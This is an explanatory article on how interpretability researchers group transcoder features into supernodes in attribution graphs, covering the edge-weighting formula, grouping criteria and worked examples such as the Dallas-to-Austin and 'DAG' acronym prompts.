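# Grouping interpretable features into supernodes in attribution graphs

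## Features, attribution graphs and the need for supernodes

A supernode is a set of nodes in an attribution graph that a researcher treats as one unit. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the pieces of text in the prompt, the internal features that became active, and the words the model might produce next. Its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. Researchers use these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. Most graphs are too large to read node by node, so researchers merge related nodes into a handful of labelled supernodes.

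The method in its present form comes from two companion papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and tests it on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

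### From neurons to features

Both models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a position, using large collections of neurons. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token it could output next.

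Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. The usual explanation for this is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a substitute whose units, called features, are easier to name. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and looks at the tokens it makes more likely. Some features, mostly in late layers, mainly promote a particular token or kind of token. These output features get labels of the form "say X", such as "say Austin".

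The features come from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of its features at zero on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads from, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes to. When the residual stream points far enough along the encoder vector, the feature activates and adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the transcoder's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The CLT therefore estimates each MLP output by summing the contributions of all active features at that layer and earlier ones.

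Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the small model and up to 30 million for Haiku. An average of 88 features were active per token in the small model's largest CLT, and 235 in Haiku's. When the 10-million-feature CLT replaced all of the small model's MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

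### Building and pruning the graph

Errors of that size would spoil an explanation, so the graph describes a corrected version of the substitute, called the local replacement model, which holds for one prompt only. At every layer and position, this model adds an error term equal to whatever the CLT got wrong there. It also copies the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors on that prompt and freezes them, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the input of another linear. With these corrections, the outputs match the original exactly. Matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis.

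The graph has a node for each prompt token, for each active feature at each position, for each error term and for the likeliest outputs. *Circuit Tracing* adds output tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. The edge from a source node *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight sums over every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether the path runs straight up the residual stream or passes through frozen attention heads. It is "virtual" because the original model contains no such connection as a single number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them then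 has a weight of 2. Adding up all the edges into the "Texas" feature gives its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it switches on. The whole table of edge weights, with one row per target and one column per source, is the graph's adjacency matrix.

Because attention is frozen, however, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku's graph has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features but omits how the earlier "Aunt" directed attention to "Sally", and grouping nodes cannot recover that missing step.

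Even for a short prompt, the raw graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes those that matter little to the output, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*.
2. Add up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes, of any length: B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
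3. Score each node by its total influence on the output logits, weighting each logit by its probability.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence, then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Pruning with these default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Other groups report similar sizes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports 600 to 5,000 features in a graph for a short factual prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports about 585 features per graph after pruning to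 70% of the influence, and 40 to 80 after pruning to 40%.

Why not simply prune harder? One acronym prompt in *Circuit Tracing* gives an idea of the price. The measure is a completeness score, which reflects how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still explains:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
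| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning also ranks nodes by influence without ever merging them, and no threshold fixes this. If five features do the same job, a strict threshold may delete two and leave three. The graph then still contains redundant nodes and understates the group's total influence.

### Supernodes and the Dallas prompt

Supernodes deal with the redundancy by grouping feature nodes into sets. Each feature node in an attribution graph represents one feature at one token position, so a feature that fires on two words of the prompt gives two nodes, which may have different effects and may belong in different supernodes. A supernode's members can also come from different layers. After the nodes are grouped, a formula combines the edges between members into edges between supernodes, producing a much smaller graph.

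The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" (Lindsey and colleagues put "Fact:" in front of it), which a capable model completes with "Austin". A person would need two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could take the same two steps, or it could skip the first, say because it had memorised a similar sentence from its training data. We can't tell which happened from the output alone, because both give "Austin".

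In Haiku's graph, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand into supernodes with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin", while "capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". There is also a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas". Steering, which means setting features to chosen values and observing what changes, gave results consistent with the diagram. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features in their place, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

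Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind found the same circuit in Gemma-2-2B as in Haiku, using a slightly reworded prompt. "Texas" features came before "say Austin" features, and there were again direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the evidence for the middle step is a set of active features that a researcher has judged to be about Texas. Saying "the model goes through Texas" is therefore already a claim about a supernode. The Dallas case is also one of the more successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample.

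### Why one graph holds so many similar features

Supernodes are needed because a concept is often spread over several features, and the number varies between concepts. In the small model's graph for completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", six features promote a "D" in the right place, while only one does the same for the "A".

Much of this comes from feature splitting, in which the learned features are narrower than the concept of interest. A small transcoder might learn one feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one may instead learn one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. To test for splitting, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. In the smallest CLT they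 examined, with 300,000 features, *Circuit Tracing* highlights one feature that fired on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features fired on only one prompt.

This small test covers one word and one model, and it records whether a feature was active, not how much it contributed. The trend with size is still a problem, because a larger CLT captures more of the model's computation and so gives a more complete graph, but it also breaks concepts into smaller pieces.

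It is less clear what the narrow features represent. Each may pick out a real difference, for example between kinds of context that call for "during", or the transcoder may have split a single mechanism to satisfy its sparsity penalty. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same question with rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to combine dedicated "-ent" rhyme features with features for words that end in "-nt", in "-en" and in "-es". The joint report leaves open whether the model really combines features this way or whether splitting in the transcoder only makes it appear to. The answer matters for grouping because merging features restores a unit of the model if the transcoder split it, but discards a distinction the model uses if the features are separate in the model itself.

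In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. On a prompt about New York, that feature would not activate, and only the New York feature would appear in the graph. A researcher who wanted a "US city" supernode on several prompts would have to build it from different features for different cities.

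Amplification also produces duplicate features. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in size from layer to layer, so information from an early layer is drowned out unless later layers amplify it by writing it again. Per-layer transcoders, which have a separate set of features for each MLP layer, therefore learn near-copies of the same feature at successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer graph that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined them all into features at layer 1. Much of the later work lacks this benefit. For example, Patel and colleagues use single-layer transcoders for their graphs.

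*Circuit Tracing* does not settle on one cause for the surplus of similar features. It concludes that an individual feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to some component of the mechanism, and that a supernode captures that component more completely.

### The cost of grouping by hand

To build supernodes manually, a researcher inspects each feature's activating examples, groups features that seem to play similar roles, and revises the groups by trial and error. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, a figure they credit to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Birardi and Paulo say an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also gives two hours, citing a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs. These look like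 practitioners' estimates rather than measured times, but they agree closely enough to use for planning.

Manual grouping gives a selective picture of a graph. In fifteen hand-annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, annotators had grouped about 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes and left the rest ungrouped.

Spending an hour or two per graph is manageable for a case study but impractical for a survey. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint report, and annotating them all at this rate would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours. The work also does not carry over well from one prompt to the next because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, different features from the same family may be active on each. They call the manual step labour-intensive and add that it probably loses information.

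## How edges between supernodes are computed

The edges of an attribution graph connect single features, but a diagram of supernodes needs one number for each pair of groups. Researchers choose the groups by hand. In the interface of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025, users group nodes by holding down the G key and clicking on them. Ameisen and colleagues call this grouping "inherently somewhat subjective", but they compute the edges between the groups with a fixed formula.

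### The formula

For a source group S and a target group T, the edge has the weight

edge(S→T) = Σₜ [ e(t) × Σₛ A′(t, s) ] / Σₜ e(t)

where t runs over the members of T and s over the members of S.

A′(t, s) is the normalised weight of the edge from source s to target t, expressed as a share of t's total input. Raw edge weights are hard to compare across targets because a weight of 2 is 4% of the input to a feature with a total input of 50, but about 67% for a feature with a total input of 3.

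The factor e(t), which Ameisen and colleagues write as *frac_external*, is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. It is 1 for a member of T that gets no input from other members and close to 0 for one that gets nearly all its input from them.

The calculation takes three steps:

1. For each member of T, add up the shares of its input that come from members of S.
2. Multiply each of these sums by that member's external share.
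3. Add the results and divide by the sum of the external shares.

The formula therefore sums over source features and averages over target features. Six similar source features produce a stronger edge than one of them would alone, but making the target group larger does not by itself strengthen its incoming edges.

This asymmetry also affects steering. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues steered the single-feature group "say _A" with a factor of −1, which reverses its activation, and the output hardly changed. They needed a factor of −5 to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group's size and partly to "say _A" acting on the output through "say DA_".

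### A worked example

Suppose T has two members, X and Y. Y gets all of its input from outside T, so its external share is 1.0. X gets half of its input from Y, so its external share is 0.5. The source group S supplies 0.3 of X's input and 0.6 of Y's. The edge is then

(0.5 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5

A plain mean would give (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45. The weighted figure is higher because Y, which S drives more strongly, counts twice as much as X.

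*Compressing networks with super nodes* (2017), a network-science paper on finding communities in large networks, instead adds up the weights of all edges between two groups, which would give 0.9 here. This makes sense when an edge represents a quantity of connections, but the total grows with the size of both groups. If T contained two more features just like X and Y, the total would double to 1.8, and we could no longer read it as a share.

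*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, also uses a sum, but it only merges nodes that represent the same feature at different positions. It adds up their signed effects on a single target. This just regroups the terms of a sum, so the total attribution to that target doesn't change. Merging the sources in Ameisen and colleagues' formula also preserves the total, but the averaging over targets that follows does not.

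### Why members that draw on their own group count for less

An edge into a supernode is meant to show what drives the group from outside. Members that mostly repeat what other members have already computed provide little information about these outside influences, and in a plain mean they would dilute the edge.

The near-copies of a feature that per-layer transcoders learn at successive layers show most clearly why the weighting matters. For example, a supernode might contain a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in which only the earliest gets input from outside the group, 70% of it from S, and each of the others gets all its input from the feature before it. A plain mean over the seven gives an edge of 0.1. In the weighted formula, the six later copies get no weight because their external share is 0, so the edge is 0.7 however many copies the transcoder learned.

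The weighting reduces the influence of internal input without removing it. In the worked example, X also gets 0.2 of its input from sources outside both S and T, and Y gets 0.4 from such sources. Applying the same weights to every source gives:

| Source of T's input | Plain mean | Weighted by external share |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Everything else outside T | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| T itself | 0.25 | 0.17 |

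The edge of 0.5 is a weighted average of how much each member of T depends on S. This is slightly different from the share of T's external input that S supplies. The two members together get 1.5 units of external input, and S supplies 0.9 of them, or 60%. The edges from outside add up to 0.83, not 1, so they can't be read as shares of T's external input.

Edges between features only run from earlier layers to later ones, so the earliest feature in a supernode can't get any input from its own group, and its external share is always 1. This keeps the denominator from being zero, but it also means that an early feature counts in full even if it barely matters to the output. For example, a researcher might mistakenly put a layer-1 feature for the word "Dallas" into the "Texas" supernode. That feature gets nearly all of its input from the token "Dallas", so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" will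 look stronger than it would with only the real Texas features.

### Whether the edges keep their signs

A raw edge can be negative, because one feature can inhibit another. The matrix that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning loses these signs, since the algorithm takes absolute values before rescaling. If A′ were that matrix, every edge between supernodes would be positive, and readers couldn't tell promotion from suppression in the diagram.

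The published interface appears to divide each edge by the total absolute input to the target feature and keep the edge's sign. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show 35 inputs to one feature in the "say DA_" supernode. These range from +0.098 to −0.020, and their absolute values add up to 1.00. Dividing by the net input would work badly because positive and negative inputs partly cancel. A feature with inputs of +5 and −4, for example, has a net input of 1, so the positive source would seem to supply 500% of it.

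Their diagram for the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport also has negative edges from basketball features to the output "football". A′ in the formula is therefore more likely to be signed than not, though neither piece of evidence proves it.

Sorting the 35 inputs by source shows how much the choice matters in practice:

| Source | Nodes | Sum with signs | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
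| "Analytics" | 4 | +0.251 | 0.251 |
| "Digital" | 3 | +0.160 | 0.160 |
| "say D_" | 3 | +0.107 | 0.107 |
| "say/continue an acronym" | 2 | +0.064 | 0.064 |
| "say _A" | 1 | +0.038 | 0.038 |
| "Group" | 3 | −0.009 | 0.023 |
| Error nodes | 5 | +0.104 | 0.144 |
| Other features and tokens | 14 | +0.136 | 0.214 |

None of this feature's inputs come from another "say DA_" feature, so its external share is 1 and it enters the group's average at full weight. The two sums are identical for most of the supernodes. The order of the sources also looks sensible, because "Analytics" and "Digital" rank highest, and suppressing either of them affected "say DA_" in the steering experiments.

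The "Group" supernode is the exception. One of its features slightly promotes the target and two inhibit it, so the signed sum is close to zero and the absolute sum is more than twice as large. These values are too small to affect the explanation of the acronym. If they were larger, strong opposing effects could cancel in the signed edge, and the unsigned edge would show a strong effect without its direction.

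The table also shows the effect of group size. The three "say D_" features contribute 0.036 each on average, and the single "say _A" feature contributes 0.038. These values are almost equal, so the threefold difference between the two sums comes from the number of features.

### What the calculation discards

Combining the edges between two groups into a single number loses information, most obviously about which member of T received the input. In the worked example, S supplied 0.3 of X's input and 0.6 of Y's. If S supplied none of X's input and 0.75 of Y's, the edge would still be 0.5. This matters when a diagram has three groups in a row, because S may drive one member of T while a different member drives the third group. The diagram then shows a path from S through T to the third group, even though no single feature in T links the two.

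The edge also doesn't show how many features S contains or how much each one contributes. For example, the sum is 0.3 whether six features supply 0.05 each or one supplies 0.3 and the other five supply nothing. A researcher who suppresses one of the six would expect a small effect in the first case, and either the whole effect or none in the second, depending on the feature.

Normalisation also removes the scale of the input, so a strongly driven feature and a barely active one count equally if their external shares are the same. The formula has no term for how much a member influences the output, although the pruning step has already computed a score for this.

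Grouping also discards the order of layers within a supernode. An attribution graph has no loops, because every edge between features leads to a later layer, but a supernode graph can have them. Suppose one supernode has features at layers 2 and 10, and another has a feature at layer 6. If the layer 2 feature promotes the layer 6 feature, which in turn promotes the layer 10 feature, the formula produces an edge in each direction between the two supernodes. This looks like feedback, although no feature in the model affects itself. Such loops are more likely when the grouping method ignores layers. The automated pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* ignores a feature's layer, its token position and the attribution flowing between features, which the paper lists among its limitations.

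Researchers can limit the loss by keeping the detailed graph alongside the merged one. *DifFRACT* builds and expands its graph with separate nodes for every position and merges them only afterwards. It uses maps of where each feature fires to recover some of the positions. For example, on the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the maps show that three "left" features fire on the phrase about the red house and on its location word. The merged graph alone would not show this.

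Finally, a supernode diagram omits whatever the researcher left ungrouped. For the "say DA_" feature above, about a third of the absolute input comes from error nodes and features outside any supernode. The normalisation still includes this input, so the visible edges are the right size, but a reader can't tell from the diagram alone how much is missing.

### Why members should promote each other and agree in sign

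These losses matter less when the members of a group behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the nodes in a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on downstream nodes.

When the features in supernode T promote each other, it is reasonable to say that supernode S drives T as a whole. Suppose X and Y are both in T. If Y promotes X, then input from S that raises Y also raises X, so it matters less that the edge doesn't show which of them S acts on directly. If Y inhibits X, the same input could raise Y and lower X. The edge from S to T would still be positive, even though part of T became less active.

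The sum over sources stays meaningful when the members of S all affect a target with the same sign. If one member adds 0.3 to a target and another subtracts 0.3, their signed sum is zero, so the graph shows no edge even though both features act on the target. The signs only have to agree for each target separately, so a group can promote one target and inhibit another. The basketball features in the Michael Jordan example raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". This works as long as every member does both.

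Both conditions are preferences, and the published examples do not always meet them. The "Group" features have edges of different signs to the "say DA_" feature, as the table shows. The three "Digital" features, which Ameisen and colleagues use to introduce supernodes, all have positive edges to the same downstream nodes, so they agree in sign. But the interface places all three at layer 1, and features in the same layer have no edges between them, so they cannot promote each other. Agreement in sign seems to be the more important condition, because features that work in parallel can form a coherent group without internal edges, while features with opposite effects make the combined edge misleading.

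Signs are worth checking because features that respond to the same input can have different effects. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automated method for grouping features, reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. The paper measures violations of Ameisen and colleagues' preference as the fraction of feature pairs within a cluster whose contributions to the candidate outputs all have opposite signs. A pair that disagrees on nine outputs out of ten does not count as a violation, so a low score means that few pairs are complete opposites, but a good deal of cancellation can remain. The measure also covers only effects on the output, whereas the preference applies to every downstream node, including other features.

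## Three grounds for grouping: contexts, token effects and connections

The edge formula takes the groups as given, so its results depend on which features the researcher grouped together. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that activate in similar contexts, sometimes features with similar effects on tokens ("embedding or logit effects"), and sometimes features with similar input and output edges. They choose among these criteria based on what they are claiming about the mechanism, and they don't rank the criteria or combine them into a score.

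Each criterion relies on different evidence. Contexts come from a large collection of text, token effects follow from the weights of the model and the transcoder, and connections come from a single prompt. Two features can therefore look similar by one criterion but not by another.

### Similar activation contexts

To compare contexts, a researcher reads text snippets where each feature fires, with the active tokens highlighted. In the interface of Ameisen and colleagues, the snippets come from public datasets and range from the strongest activations to almost none. The weaker examples are worth reading too, because a feature that looks consistent in its strongest examples often responds to unrelated things at low activation.

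Grouping features by the contexts they fire in works best for input features, which are common in early layers and fire on one token or a few closely related ones. A few snippets are usually enough to see that two features respond to "digital". It can also work for abstract features in the middle layers if their shared context is easy to name. For example, for the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which Gemma-2-2B should continue with "are", *circuit-tracer* shows a feature that appears to fire at the end of plural subjects.

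Features that fire in similar contexts can be influential on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped features that fire on texts in many languages. Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

The main weakness is that contexts show when a feature is active but not what it does. The sample of texts can also be misleading. When labelling features for addition, Ameisen and colleagues struggled to tell whether some features responded only to a limited set of inputs or seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset.

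### Similar effects on tokens

A feature's logit effect on a token is how much the feature directly raises or lowers that token's score. Leaving normalisation aside, it is a dot product:

effect(f, v) = d(f) · u(v)

where d(f) is the feature's decoder vector (or the sum of its decoder vectors, for a cross-layer feature) and u(v) is the direction that the model uses to score token v. The interface lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. An embedding effect is presumably the counterpart at the other end of the model, meaning how strongly each input token directly drives the feature.

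Grouping by logit effects suits output features, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the lists of promoted tokens are generally more meaningful in late layers. It helps with cases like Haiku's narrow "during" features, which promote the same word but might be kept separate by a researcher who compared contexts.

However, the lists cover only direct effects, and early features act mostly through other features. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features contribute to "DAG" mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later. The tokens that an "Analytics" feature promotes directly may have nothing to do with acronyms.

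A clear logit effect can also be a poor guide to a feature's role on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues studied "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27. The "4 + 5" features directly promote "9", just as they would if the sum ended there. But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and in combination with these, the "4 + 5" features also drive circuits that use 9 as an intermediate result. Grouping by logit effect would put the "4 + 5" features with features for answering "9", the wrong answer here.

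### Similar connections

The remaining criterion is how features connect to other nodes. In *circuit-tracer*, clicking on a node shows the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. Two features are candidates for the same supernode if these lists are similar and the edges have the same signs.

Edges are most useful in the middle layers, where contexts can be hard to summarise and token lists hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues say that the abstract features in these layers take more work to label, and that labelling them may involve all three kinds of evidence. Unlike contexts and logit effects, edges also describe what a feature does on the prompt being studied.

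A researcher needs to compare both incoming and outgoing edges. In the Dallas diagram for Haiku, "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", but their incoming edges distinguish them, since "Dallas" drives "Texas" and "capital" drives "say a capital". Steering supported keeping them separate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and "say a capital" hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely intact.

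*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) tested hand-made supernodes on Neuronpedia by suppressing them. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", while suppressing the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. The two groups therefore have different functions, although Lin adds that this does not prove the circuit hypothesis correct.

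Grouping features by their edges has its own problems. Two features can have the same neighbours on one prompt and different ones on another. The graph can also miss connections because attention is frozen. In the prompts about opposites, the "antonym" features seem to affect the "large" features by changing attention patterns, so the graph has no edge for this crucial interaction. We can also infer what a feature represents from its edges only if someone has already labelled its neighbours, usually from their contexts or token effects.

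### Why three "Digital" features form one group

The acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" shows how the criteria work together. The answer, "DAG", is a single token, so the model has to produce all three letters at once. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. These letter features then promote "say DAG" features and the output.

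Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to it in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the word's first letter, "D", matters on this prompt, and because all three have positive edges to the same downstream nodes.

Contexts alone don't settle whether to merge the features, which respond to the same word but to different uses of it. Logit effects probably help little at layer 1. The strongest argument for the group is that its features share downstream nodes. This makes the label "Digital" slightly misleading, because it names the word rather than the initial letter that justifies the merger.

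The same grouping could be a mistake on a prompt whose completion depends on the meaning of "digital". Suppose one feature responds to the word in writing about electronics and another responds to it in medical writing, where it means "of the fingers". For the prompt "The surgeon repaired the digital", the medical feature might promote "nerve" and the electronics feature "camera". If the model answers "nerve", the difference between the two features explains the answer, and a single "Digital" supernode would hide that difference.

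This example is invented, but a Dallas graph that Patel and colleagues annotated contains a similar case. One feature in that graph fires on "capital" in texts about loans and financial markets, whereas the prompt uses the word to mean a seat of government. They instruct the language model that does the grouping to keep such a feature out of the group for the correct sense and to put it in a separate one with a name like "capital (general)". If the prompt were an acronym containing the word "Capital", though, it would make sense to merge the financial and political features, because both would stand for a word that starts with "C".

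Researchers can judge which aspect of a word matters by checking which of its features most influence the output. For the prompts about opposites, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that seemed simply to fire on the word "small". They chose the most influential ones, which appeared to represent size. When they replaced these with heat-related features from the word "hot", Haiku gave opposites of "hot" in all three languages.

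### "Texas" and "say Texas"

A "Texas" feature fires on the name of the state or on places in it. A "say Texas" feature fires where the name is likely to come next, for example on "of" in "the state of", and promotes "Texas" as the next token. The two features share a topic but have different roles, and this difference is essential on the Dallas prompt, where the model has to use the fact that Dallas is in Texas without answering "Texas".

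Patel and colleagues treat the separation of "X" from "say X" as a hard rule. If the highlighted tokens are content words, the feature represents the concept. If they are structural words such as prepositions and articles, and the same concept keeps appearing after them, it is a "say X" feature. Here are four features from their Dallas graph:

| Feature | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Texas and places in Texas | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
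| say "governor" | State names and the word "State" | "governor" |
| City / city list | Names of major cities, and lists of them | "Seattle", "Chicago", "London" |
| say capital city | Prepositions and articles before place names | "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" |

How these features are grouped depends on the criterion. "Say governor" belongs with "Texas" if we group by context, since both fire on the names of states, and "city list" belongs with "say capital city" if we group by token effects, since both promote cities. The "Texas" feature also promotes the word "Texas", so a researcher who looked only at promoted tokens could easily confuse it with a "say Texas" feature.

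Grouping features only when they share both a topic and a role avoids these mergers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does this by defining a supernode as a group of features with the same role and the same name.

Hand-made groups don't always follow this rule. In *circuit-tracer*, the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B has a supernode labelled "capital cities / say a capital city", with four features from layers 7, 16, 17 and 21, all active on the final word, "is". The label covers both a topic and an output role. This is harmless if the claim is only that the model represents Texas before it answers "Austin". It would be a problem for a claim about where the model goes from representing capital cities to naming one, because the layer 7 and layer 21 features might be on opposite sides of that transition.

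One of the best-known results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* depends on separating features that share a topic but play different roles. Haiku was completing a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features that were active at the line break, before the second line began, and that promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. This is evidence that the model planned the rhyme. Merging all the rabbit features by topic would have put them in one "rabbit" box and hidden that evidence.

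### A feature for 6 and 9 mistaken for a sum ending in 5

Contexts and token effects sometimes agree but are still misleading. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku has a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. It promotes features that represent a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the 6-and-9 feature for one of these sum features because of the text that followed it in the examples.

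Some of the contexts that Lindsey and colleagues publish make this mistake understandable. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature helps the model predict the year 1995. That year is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded, but the citation doesn't mention 1959. Another is a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements took 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that one starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. A reader can see the 5 in both texts, but has to work out where the 9 comes from.

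Checking the feature's logit effect would not have exposed the error, because the 6-and-9 feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5. The researchers could test arithmetic features better by running all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature fired. A feature for sums ending in 5 should fire on 1,000 of these prompts, including 7 + 8 and 1 + 4, while a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 should fire on only 200.

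The two kinds of feature also have to be separate steps. Before its threshold, a feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second. If we write h(a, b) for the total input when the last digits are a and b, it follows that

h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)

A feature that reads two numbers directly, adding a contribution from each, cannot detect every sum ending in 5 without also firing on other sums. If its input is high for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must also be high for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. Separate features for pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8 solve this by promoting a common feature for sums ending in 5. Merging every feature related to "5" would remove this intermediate step from the diagram.

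The original model may not work this way. Lindsey and colleagues, in the joint report with other organisations, cite evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. They suggest that transcoders may split this structure into separate lookup features. The labelling mistake is informative either way, because it concerns what the transcoder's feature responds to.

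Few other subjects can be checked so completely. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the errors must be for refusal features, which come in dozens of gradations and have no equivalent of a 100-by-100 grid. They suspect that supernodes such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" combine features with specialised roles at different depths.

### Should the claim decide the criterion?

Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever property matters for their claim. The main argument for this is that which properties are relevant varies between prompts. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single runs rather than general algorithms, so a supernode only needs to describe what its members do on one prompt.

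The "Michael Jordan" supernode is an extreme example. It contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that also respond to unrelated concepts, including one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it is reasonable to treat all of these features as carrying information about Jordan, though the grouping would make no sense as a general category.

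The right level of detail also depends on the prompt. In the Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues would allow features for nearby Southern states to form one supernode, with a separate one for "Texas". For a prompt about Louisiana, Louisiana would presumably need the separate supernode.

The objection is that this lets the researcher choose whichever grouping supports their preferred explanation. Even ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Most would be absurd, but several will often be defensible, especially if the researcher can form one group by contexts and the next by edges.

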